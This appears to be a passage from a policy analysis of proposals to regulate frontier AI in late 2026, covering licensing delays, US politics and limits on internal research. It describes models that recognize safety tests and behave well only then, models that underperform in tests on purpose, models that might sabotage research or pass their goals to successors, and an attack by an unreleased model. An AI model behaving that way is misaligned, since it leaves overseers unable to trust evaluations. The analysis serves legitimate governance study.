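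Laws that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute, such as the 10^26 mathematical operations in SB 1047, can miss capable models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives this as another reason to regulate companies. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it has longer to think, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small model beat many frontier models at coding and math but almost certainly fell below the SB 1047 threshold. Officials would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing power used to generate training data.

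Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply rules to any company whose annual spending on AI research or computing power passes a set amount. They take no position on how strict the rules should be, so their approach could be used with anything from disclosure requirements to licensing. Anthropic's June proposal has the weakness they describe, because if the review took a month, a developer would have a good reason to keep a strong model just under the threshold.

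### What a 30-day review costs

The delay from a review depends on when it starts. Suppose a company's own tests before release take *T* days, and the authority begins its review on day *s* of those tests and takes *R* days. If the authority approves the model, then:

*added delay = s + R − T, or zero if that is negative*

The table below shows the effect of a 30-day review if the company's own tests take 42 days. The 42 days, and the 60 days for repairs in the last row, are illustrative.

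| How the review goes | Review starts | Final decision | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alongside the company's tests | Day 0 | Day 30 | None |
| Halfway through them | Day 21 | Day 51 | 9 days |
| After them | Day 42 | Day 72 | 30 days |
| After them, and the authority refuses; 60 days of repairs and a second review follow | Day 42 | Day 162 | 120 days |

The voluntary review under the June order may add no delay, because it can fit inside the time a careful company already spends on testing. But developers often change a model while they test it, so the authority may approve a different version in an early review from the one customers get. If the law required a review of the final version, the delay would be closer to 30 days.

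Refusals can add more delay than the standard waiting time. If the authority reviews models after the company's tests and refuses one in four, the average delay is 52.5 days, and more than half of that comes from the refused models. The threat of refusal may also lead companies to test longer before they apply, adding to the delay the authority imposes.

### Why research could carry on

A license that applies only to release would mostly delay customers, because internal research can continue. Suppose each model faces a 30-day review after the company's tests, and compare a rule for release alone with one under which training of the next model must also wait for approval:

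| Generation | Days late with a license for release only | Days late if the next training run also waits |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 30 | 60 |
| Third | 30 | 90 |
| Fourth | 30 | 120 |

If only release requires a license, customers get each model a month late, but new models still come out at the same rate. If training has to wait too, the delays add up. A one-month delay would slow a developer that normally takes 26 weeks per generation by about 14%, less than the one-fifth reduction that would count as a slowdown. The 52.5-day average delay would slow it by 22%, which is enough if the whole frontier slows by that much.

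Requiring a license for release could slightly speed up research. A company that has set aside chips to serve a new model can use them for experiments while it waits for the license, especially if it treats its chips as a shared pool, as Anthropic does. Over time, lost sales would leave the company with less money for new chips. A month's wait probably wouldn't matter much to a company with Anthropic's cash, but repeated refusals might.

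The June export controls may have been an exception. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, writes that foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier companies. It is unclear whether Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the two models for internal research as well as on its public services. If they did, a rule about customers also slowed work on the next model.

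Safety is another reason to doubt that a release license is enough. It would have missed the model behind the Hugging Face attack, and *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) makes the same point about attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States. Mint adds that holding back several generations of models would give great power to the few people with access, and that releasing them later would suddenly increase what everyone else could do. Strict release licensing would make both problems worse by widening the gap between internal and public models.

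### Protection for large companies

A common objection is that licensing helps the companies that are already ahead. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can afford compliance and influence shared standards more easily than new competitors can.

This is a serious worry for a law that covers AI in general, but less so for one limited to the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms there, and their systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to build. A newcomer with that much money can probably pay for a safety test, but waiting is a bigger problem for it. During a three-month refusal, Google would still have income from its other businesses, while a startup with one model may have nothing else to sell.

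Official discretion could distort the market more than compliance costs do. Ball, who now works at OpenAI, opposes a licensing agency like the one for drugs, partly because the AI industry and its opponents would both put political pressure on it. He also thinks licensing would concentrate too much power over such a fundamental technology. Events in the summer of 2026 gave this fear some support. The Fable restrictions followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and Mint says that suspicions of a government grudge eased only when the government appeared to make OpenAI limit its model as well. Anthropic proposes writing the permitted grounds for refusal into the law, which would help if courts could review the decisions quickly.

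Whether licensing covers every leading company matters more to the forecast than whether it is fair, because delaying only one company hardly slows the frontier. Entrenching the incumbents might contribute to a slowdown, since in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues each team takes more care when it has fewer competitors. But customers would lose from entrenchment, so the slowdown would be a poor reason to welcome it.

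### An authority that can keep up

Hatheway doubts that the government could judge the models well. Most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that already evaluates models, relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Ball doubts that any single agency could cover all the risks of such a general technology.

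Anthropic's proposal partly addresses both problems. Testing for four named risks is a much smaller job than testing for everything AI might do, and private testers can pay salaries that a government agency can't. But if developers could choose their testers, the testers would be competing for business from the companies they judge, and a strict one might lose customers. The government would need enough expertise of its own to notice when testers were being too lenient.

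A licensing authority's staffing could affect the delay as much as the strictness of its standard. Between September 3 and November 18, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released at least 11 advanced models, about one a week. If each review took 30 days, the authority would have needed to run more than four at a time to keep up. With only two review teams, it would have finished about five and left six unfinished. If releases continued at that rate, the queue would keep growing until companies submitted fewer models or the authority approved them with less scrutiny.

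Officials under that pressure would probably take the second course. Companies would complain about every week of delay, while the dangers of a hasty approval would be much harder for the public to see. An understaffed authority might therefore begin with long waits, followed by reviews that are quick and not very demanding.

### When the model knows it is a test

Even a skilled authority depends on tests, which models such as GPT-6 Astra often recognize. An example with invented numbers shows how much this could weaken a license. Suppose one new model in ten has a dangerous tendency, and a test exposes it in 80% of such models when they don't recognize the test. A clean result then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. If dangerous models recognize the test half the time, and always behave well when they do, the test exposes only 40% of them, and a clean result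 lowers the chance only to about 6%. Repeating the test would help if models recognized it at random, but not if the same clue revealed it every time.

Tests of what a model can do are more reliable than tests of what it would choose to do. A model that breaks into a well-defended system during a test has that ability, although one that fails might be holding back. Ordinary tests still catch real faults, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But the government learned of Fable's jailbreak only after launch, which is a good reason for a licensing authority to be able to withdraw licenses as well as grant them.

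Westover and Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think case-by-case regulation is doomed because nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports. thezvi has a similar worry about mandatory risk reports, which he thinks a company could game fairly easily. These are strong arguments against treating approval as proof of safety, but weaker arguments against having a review at all, since a poor test can still stop an obviously dangerous model.

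How much delay unreliable tests cause depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under Amodei's proposals, the government would apparently have to show that a model is dangerous before blocking it. Today's tests would rarely provide enough evidence for that, so a veto would probably add very little delay. A license that required developers to show that their models are safe could add far more than 30 days, because they might have to wait months for better tests or for a long period of monitored use by a few customers.

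## Whether binding rules will be adopted

Congress could require licenses for frontier models, but President Trump opposes slowing AI down and can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029. Democrats won both chambers in the November 3 midterm elections and seem more eager to regulate AI, but they don't have enough seats to override a veto.

### The Trump administration

In September 2026, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He has called warnings about AI a "hoax" (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). He resists a slowdown because he is concerned that China would gain an advantage, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Vice President JD Vance is suspicious of companies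 that are, in his words, "begging the government to regulate them".

On October 4 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026). Giving the job to an intelligence chief suggests that the White House sees advanced AI largely as a security matter. The appointment does not by itself give anyone the power to approve or block models.

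Trump may be more flexible on AI regulation than his slogans suggest. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that he has encouraged the companies to police themselves but has also expressed openness to more guardrails. The 18-day export controls on Anthropic's models in June also showed that his administration can restrict a model much faster than Congress can, and lift the restrictions just as quickly.

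Federal agencies can also act under older laws. On September 30 a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026). The FTC can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, so the investigation could end in a settlement that holds a developer to its safety promises, but it is much less likely to produce a licensing system.

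### The new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers for the first time since 2023, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). By December 1 they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. With everyone voting, a bill that every Democrat supported would still need some Republicans:

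| Step | Votes needed | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

Finding four Republican senators to support a moderate bill looks possible, but finding the 11 needed to override a veto would be far harder, because they would have to defy their own president. Shortly before the election, Trump said of a Democratic Congress, "I'll become Mr. Veto," then added that "at some point we'll probably make deals."

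Democrats could make AI rules harder to veto by attaching them to a bill that the government needs, such as the annual defense or spending bill. In November, members of both parties were trying to do this with limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Lau and colleagues report that the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported adding the limits to the defense bill. The AI measure most likely to pass quickly was therefore aimed at China rather than at the pace of American developers.

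Several bills would affect the developers directly. This list draws mainly on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey:

| Bill | Sponsors | Status | Main effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | In the House; Trahan is rewriting it | Audits, incident reports and emergency federal orders |
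| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Introduced in both chambers in September | A pause in advanced development until a new agency exists |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Ro Khanna (D) | Planned | A ban on models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D) | Lieu plans to push for it | A duty to be able to shut systems down |
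| SAFE AI Act | Mark Warner (D) | Part of a framework published in July | Federal testing and verification of models |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley (R), Chris Murphy (D) | Proposed | Liability for hacking by AI agents |

None of the bills had become law by early December. Any that the old Congress doesn't pass before January will have to be reintroduced in the new one.

The FRONTIER Act is the most important of these bills for the forecast because it has sponsors from both parties and covers research. It would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This power would apply even to models the public never sees, but the standard is so strict that it would rarely delay anything. Trahan's new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.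 These requirements could reveal a great deal about companies' research but wouldn't force anyone to stop it.

The Sanders and Casar bill would slow development far more. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured systems, and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can already do the second and arguably the first, so the bill might apply to models already on sale, depending on how many of the criteria a model must meet. A bill that broad has little chance of surviving a Trump veto, though it may make the FRONTIER Act look moderate.

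Democrats also haven't agreed on who should write the rules. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer held off a challenger for the Democratic leadership who had backed a joint committee. More encouragingly for supporters of regulation, over two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

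### What voters want

Majorities of both parties tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast and that the government should do more. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes a national survey by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. The Pulse of NH carried a second, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, and Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) covers Georgia alone:

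| Poll | Sample | View | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | AI technology in the US is developing too quickly | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 9–13 | 2,545 adults | The federal government is not doing enough to regulate the growth and development of AI | About 67% | 80% | 54% |
| Georgia, October 7–15 | 1,000 likely voters | The US government should do more to regulate the use of AI, rather than companies regulating themselves | Nearly 70% | 82% | 61% |

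The Georgia question offered a choice between government regulation and self-regulation, which probably increased support for government regulation, but three polls with different wording gave similar results. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China, so Trump's main argument against a slowdown seems to persuade fewer people than the argument for control.

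None of these questions covered licensing or controls on research, or how much people would give up for them. Voters don't strongly associate AI with one party. Asked in the ABC poll which party they trusted more to handle AI, 49% of respondents said neither, while 26% chose the Democrats and 19% the Republicans.

AI mattered in the midterms, mostly because of data centers. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Some accounts describe the question as covering both AI and data centers, so it can't show how much voters cared about frontier safety in particular. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but the economy,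 corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress by their records and statements on AI, and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI "boosters". This isn't decisive, because the article doesn't report how many boosters won. Republicans were more favorable to data centers than Democrats, so a bad election for Republicans would have removed many boosters whatever voters thought about AI. The two parties' average positions on safety and regulation were close, so voters who switched parties over data centers didn't necessarily choose a Congress with very different views on frontier models.

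Politicians did respond on data centers. Before the election, Texas governor Greg Abbott, who had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", announced a halt to new data center permits. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium on construction. Democrats who had taken hard lines against data centers also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), and voters passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centers. On November 9 the US Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from data center costs.

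Those votes show that public anger can produce binding rules when its target is visible. Limits on data centers might eventually slow frontier development by making computing power scarcer, though developers can build elsewhere. There is no comparable record yet of voters punishing a politician for opposing frontier licensing.

### The companies' support

Industry opposition often stops regulation, so calls for rules from the leading AI companies should make binding rules easier to adopt. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has proposed a government veto over dangerous models, and on September 9 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026). Lawmakers can cite both companies when opponents claim that regulation would destroy the industry.

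But companies can support regulation in general and still resist a strict bill. The one bill that Anthropic's lobbyists reportedly promoted was weaker than Amodei's own proposals, and OpenAI worked against mandatory audits in several states. Other parts of the industry spent heavily on candidates who favored faster development. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that pro-AI political groups struggled to turn that money into victories. South Carolina's Republican senator Darline Graham lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline", even though she had received $4.5 million from the industry.

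Lobbying over a bill's wording may work better than campaign spending did, because most voters won't follow a dispute over a word such as "imminent".

### Whose law would count

The companies and the White House clearly want Congress to preempt state laws, meaning that federal law would override them. This would spare developers from following different rules in different states. It also gives developers a reason to accept some federal regulation, and gives Democrats something to offer in exchange.

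Attempts to preempt state AI laws without such a trade have mostly failed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's. Neither Trump's order nor the FTC's proposal is a statute, and critics dispute whether the administration has the power it claims, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

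The administration can still stop state bills through political pressure. Utah's HB 286, from Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February the White House called the bill "unfixable", and it died in the state senate after clearing a House committee without dissent. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary, 69.5% to 30.5%, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

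More states are likely to pass AI laws in 2027, now that Democrats hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more state governments. But even ten more disclosure laws like California's would not delay a model. They would only give companies more paperwork and perhaps more embarrassment after an incident. A single large state could delay models by requiring a license, unless federal law prevented it.

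Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Fiefia as saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from adding duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan instead proposed a federal "floor" that would replace weaker state rules but leave stronger ones in place.

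If the bill passes, a federal floor would leave more room for binding rules, because California or New York could still go further. But a floor gives the industry much less of what it wants, and Obernolte has not agreed to Trahan's changes. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, says the aim should be a single standard for all 50 states. If Democrats insist on a floor, they may lose the Republican votes and the presidential signature they need. If they drop that demand, a weak federal law could block stricter state laws and leave developers with fewer constraints than if Congress had done nothing.

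### Asking a court to stop development

Judges could in principle bypass this dispute. On November 12 the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The order would also prohibit work on systems built to improve themselves continuously without human oversight, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*.

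The groups rely on California's unfair competition law. Swenson reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. The groups also claim that they had to divert resources to deal with the threat, probably to show that they suffered a loss and are entitled to sue. Much of their evidence comes from the defendants. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes the complaint as saying that the companies know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems".

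If the groups won everything they asked for, the companies would face stricter limits than under any license. That seems very unlikely, since a single state judge would have to halt the main work of five enormous companies over harms that mostly haven't happened yet, and the companies would appeal at once. The case is more likely to force the companies to hand over internal documents about their research, which lawmakers could then use. The judge might also grant a narrower order about testing or security.

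### Rules that arrive late

Legislators can delay a law's duties after passing it. The European Union's AI Act was due to apply its rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or lending, from August 2026. Six days before that deadline, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed the rules to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) notes that the Omnibus also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

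The postponement is only indirect evidence about frontier rules, because it didn't cover the Act's separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which the Commission began to enforce that August. But it does show that a government can lose confidence in complicated duties before companies have to obey them, while quickly banning something almost everyone finds repellent.

Colorado did much the same in May 2026, when it replaced its broad 2024 AI law with one based on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". An American licensing law would face the same pressure after it passed and before regulators first refused a license.

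### After the next incident

Trump's support would change the odds more than any other event. If he backed a bill, many Republican senators would probably follow him, and it would need only a few of them. He might accept a modest safety law in exchange for strong preemption of state laws, or after an incident that made self-policing politically indefensible. Without his support, binding federal rules probably won't pass before the next president takes office in 2029, though states could act sooner.

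In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real companies and probed government websites. Within five months the country had an FTC investigation, a voluntary accord, a lawsuit and many bills, but no federal statute. This suggests that it would take a worse incident to produce one, although the election campaign also left Congress little time to act. The victims were mostly organizations, and many voters may never have noticed the damage. An attack that closed hospitals or cut off electricity would be much harder for the president to dismiss.

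Even then, the easiest response would be a rule on releases. Officials can order a company to withdraw a product and confirm the same day that it has complied. To enforce a ban on certain research, they would have to define that research and inspect the company's internal work. A release rule also leaves research alone, so politicians can promise safety without being accused of handing the lead to China.

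The response would also depend on what caused the incident. If criminals used a public model to attack a hospital, Congress would ask why anyone had allowed its sale. Another attack by an unreleased model, like the one at Hugging Face, could instead push lawmakers toward rules on research. Trahan's rewrite already moves slightly in that direction, but it adds disclosures and audits, which a developer can complete while the research continues. A waiting period or a limit on training would delay companies, and the administration's fear of losing to China applies fully to those measures.

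## Controls on AI research inside companies

A waiting period or a limit on training would slow frontier development more than any rule on releases, because a release license still lets a developer use its best model to build the next one. To slow the research itself, a government has to restrict what companies do with their models and chips before they release anything.

METR guessed that about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic came from AI's help with research, Infobae reports. If Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the old rate, that help accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the pace would be about 1.2 times the old rate. By this rough calculation, banning AI from research altogether would cut Anthropic's pace by nearly 40%, about twice the reduction that would count as a slowdown.

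The effect on the whole frontier might be smaller. METR's estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If AI's help accounts for the same share of that acceleration, a ban would cut the pace by about 23%. Both results depend on METR's guess, and a rule that only delayed AI's help would reduce the pace by less.

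Existing law barely regulates AI research inside companies. California's SB 53 and the voluntary White House accord cover it, but neither they nor the EU's AI Act requires a company to get approval before using a new model in its own research. Amodei argued in June that publishing safety practices was no longer enough because AI was advancing so quickly.

### Six proposals

The most developed proposals come from Amodei's November essay and from the AI Futures Project, which calls its ideas tentative. The group would begin with a temporary pause, because that is the simplest rule to enforce, and adopt more precise rules as auditors gained experience.

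| Rule | What it would limit | How a company might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days (Amodei) | Use of a much more capable new model to improve later ones | Call capability research safety research, or improve models in steps too small to count |
| Safety standards tied to capability (Amodei) | Training or deployment beyond certain capability thresholds | Make a model underperform in tests |
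| Temporary pause (AI Futures Project) | All improvement of frontier models | Generate training data before the pause for use afterwards |
| At least 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety research (AI Futures Project) | Computing power left for capability research | Train on customers' data, or have another company generate data |
| Nine-month rule (AI Futures Project) | Use of any model less than nine months old in AI research | Use a rival's newer model |
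| Cap on assessed risk, such as 1% per company per month (AI Futures Project) | The danger that each company creates | Pressure the assessors |

Outside auditors or evaluators would check compliance with most of these rules, and the government could enforce them. A company could try to evade almost any of them by doing the forbidden work on chips that the auditors don't know about.

### How much a waiting period costs

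Amodei's waiting period would apply to a model with significantly greater capabilities than its predecessors. For the first 60 to 90 days, the developer could not use it to make future frontier models more capable, although safety work could continue. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to allow routine jobs that companies have long used AI for, such as filtering data, but prevent AI systems from building their own successors without people.

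The delay is shorter than the wait, because research continues with the older model. Suppose a company has *R* days of work left on its next generation at the old speed, and a new model would make that work *m* times as fast. Without a waiting period it needs *R/m* days. With a wait of *w* days, it does *w* days of work at the old speed and then finishes the remainder in *(R − w)/m* days. If *w* is less than *R*, the next generation arrives late by:

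*delay = w(1 − 1/m)*

For example, if a new model doubles the speed of research, waiting 14 days to use it delays research by seven days, because the work done during the wait would have taken seven days with the new model.

| Length of wait | Delay if research becomes 1.2 times as fast | Twice as fast | Five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days | 7 days | 11 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days | 48 days |
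| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days | 72 days |

*m* is probably less than 2. It measures the improvement from one model to the next, whereas METR's factor of 2 compares Anthropic's current pace with its pace in 2024 and 2025. There is some weak evidence for a larger number. In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the best internal model reported twice the productivity gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. But twice the gain for individuals doesn't mean that the whole company does research twice as fast.

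If the next generation would take 26 weeks at the old speed, a 90-day wait slows development by a fifth only if each new model makes research about 1.5 times as fast. The slowdown is 9% if research becomes 1.2 times as fast and 33% if it becomes twice as fast. The slowdown therefore grows automatically as AI becomes better at AI research. This could make the rule easier to pass, because people who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research should also expect the rule to cause very little delay.

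The formula leaves out several things:

- A careful company may already test a new model before its researchers can use it widely. If the tests take three weeks, a 14-day wait adds nothing.
- Researchers can prepare during the wait, for instance by planning experiments for the new model to run as soon as they are allowed to use it.
- Safety work with the new model may produce ideas that also improve capabilities.
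- The delays add up. At *m* = 2, 90-day waits in four successive generations would make the fourth one 180 days late.

Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. If Anthropic would have delayed deployment without its 14-day rule, the rule may add little in practice.

### The modelled delays

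The AI Futures Project has a computer model of how AI research might speed up as AI does more of it. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses this model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay the arrival of AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to nearly all white-collar work |
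|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait at every step | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait at every step | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so its effect should be smaller.

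In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues. He thinks the true delay is slightly longer. The 14-day wait, though shorter, would delay progress by more if Anthropic kept to it for years.

The nine-month rule is stricter. With 26-week generations, a new model would be too new to be used in developing its immediate successor at all, so at *m* = 2 that successor would arrive 91 days late. Customers could also be using a model before its developer was allowed to use it for research. The AI Futures Project likes this because it would give the public longer to adapt and would delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or give its successor its own goals. But the rule would also need to cover other companies' models, or a developer could use a rival's latest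 release for its research.

### Limiting computing power

Under the project's strictest compute rule, companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. This would stop frontier training while leaving ChatGPT and Claude available. Engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and those improvements would help them once the pause ended.

The 70% and 25% minimums would leave at most 5% for capability research. Current proportions are very different. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capability research and 19% to serve customers. The economist Li Gan cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers.

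Cutting a company's research computing power by half doesn't cut its speed by half, because it can drop the least useful experiments first. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that speed rises with the square root of the computing power used for research. Lowering capability research from 64% to 15% would then reduce the pace to:

*√(15/64) ≈ 0.48*

Larsen and Dean propose such a 15% cap and roughly estimate that starting it in January 2027 would delay the explosive phase of AI progress by a year. Gan's equations give a somewhat shorter delay. In his scenario, a company's total computing power doubles every six months, and without a cap, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months. With the 15% cap, this takes about 27 months. The stricter 70% and 25% minimums would extend this to about 30 months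 if safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would.

The two estimates roughly agree, but they aren't independent, because Gan takes the 18-month figure from the AI Futures Project. Neither estimate applies if AI progress has no explosive phase. The project's members disagree about whether aggressive limits would already be worthwhile, and their median forecasts for fully automated software engineering range from 2027 to 2030.

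Even so, a compute cap looks like the most reliable way to slow development. It takes effect immediately, whereas a waiting period matters most once AI is doing much of the research. elifland and romeo (*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, 2026) consider the cap about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The cap's main drawback is that much of the extra time it provides comes early, when models are less dangerous and less useful for safety research.

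Requiring only a minimum amount of computing power for safety research might not slow development at all. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take this computing power from either customers or capability research. If the company takes it from customers, new capabilities arrive on exactly the same dates. In one version of the model, this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of the value they would have received from AI services during the 18 months. The scenario is invented, so the exact numbers mean little. But a government worried about China could well prefer this kind of rule, because it would bind companies without slowing the frontier.

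### Telling safety research from capability research

Every exemption for safety work depends on separating it from work that makes models more capable, which researchers often can't do cleanly. For example, work that makes a model better at following instructions can make it both safer and more useful as a research assistant. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two and thinks a regulator, who knows less than the company, would find it very hard to classify.

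The project's solution is to make companies publish the code and results from the computing power they set aside for safety research. A company that secretly used it for capability research would pay the whole cost and then share the benefits with its rivals. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough that companies would do little harm by spending all of it on capabilities, and would increase once the rule was working.

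Publication could make safety research less relevant. Safety researchers need to study the systems their company uses, but the company won't want to publish experiments that reveal how those systems work, so it may give the safety team older or simpler models instead. The project would let auditors approve exceptions, which would bring back some of the judgment that publication was supposed to avoid.

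The simplest rule for a waiting period would ban all research with the new model except testing, but it would also deny safety researchers the best available tool. Amodei's broader exemption seems better for safety but less effective at slowing development, and it could be much less effective if companies classify borderline projects in their own favor.

### Safety cases before training continues

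According to Diario TI, Amodei would rather have a qualified agency set capability thresholds than cap compute. The agency would block the training or deployment of models that pass a threshold without matching improvements in safety. He doesn't propose values for the thresholds. OpenAI already writes safety cases before its most important reinforcement learning runs, but it judges those cases itself. Under a law, a company would have to satisfy someone outside the company before it continued.

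Controls on internal research can address a particular danger better than a general slowdown can. If a company caught a model trying to give its successor the wrong goals, it would have to withdraw that model and find a remedy. Companies would also have a reason to choose safer methods that use more computing power, such as keeping a model's reasoning in a form that people can read. A compute cap does not reward that choice.

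The delay from a required safety standard is almost impossible to predict. A government that sets one limits the danger and accepts whatever delay follows, whereas a government that caps compute chooses roughly how fast companies may go and accepts whatever danger remains. In Gan's example, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the rule allows, so safety researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. That would take about 17 months if each halving took 2.9 months with all the company's computing power, but 30 months if the researchers were only 57% as productive.

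Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in this sense. A strict standard could therefore stop development for years, while a lenient one might not delay it at all. Companies and officials would argue over every decision, and Lifland thinks this is unavoidable with today's methods of assessing risk. He still wants the government to have the power to block training, because the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own work.

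### A monthly limit on risk

The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term rule would limit danger directly. Several outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work in the coming period leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government would combine their estimates. If the combined estimate was too high, the company would have to reduce the danger or slow down.

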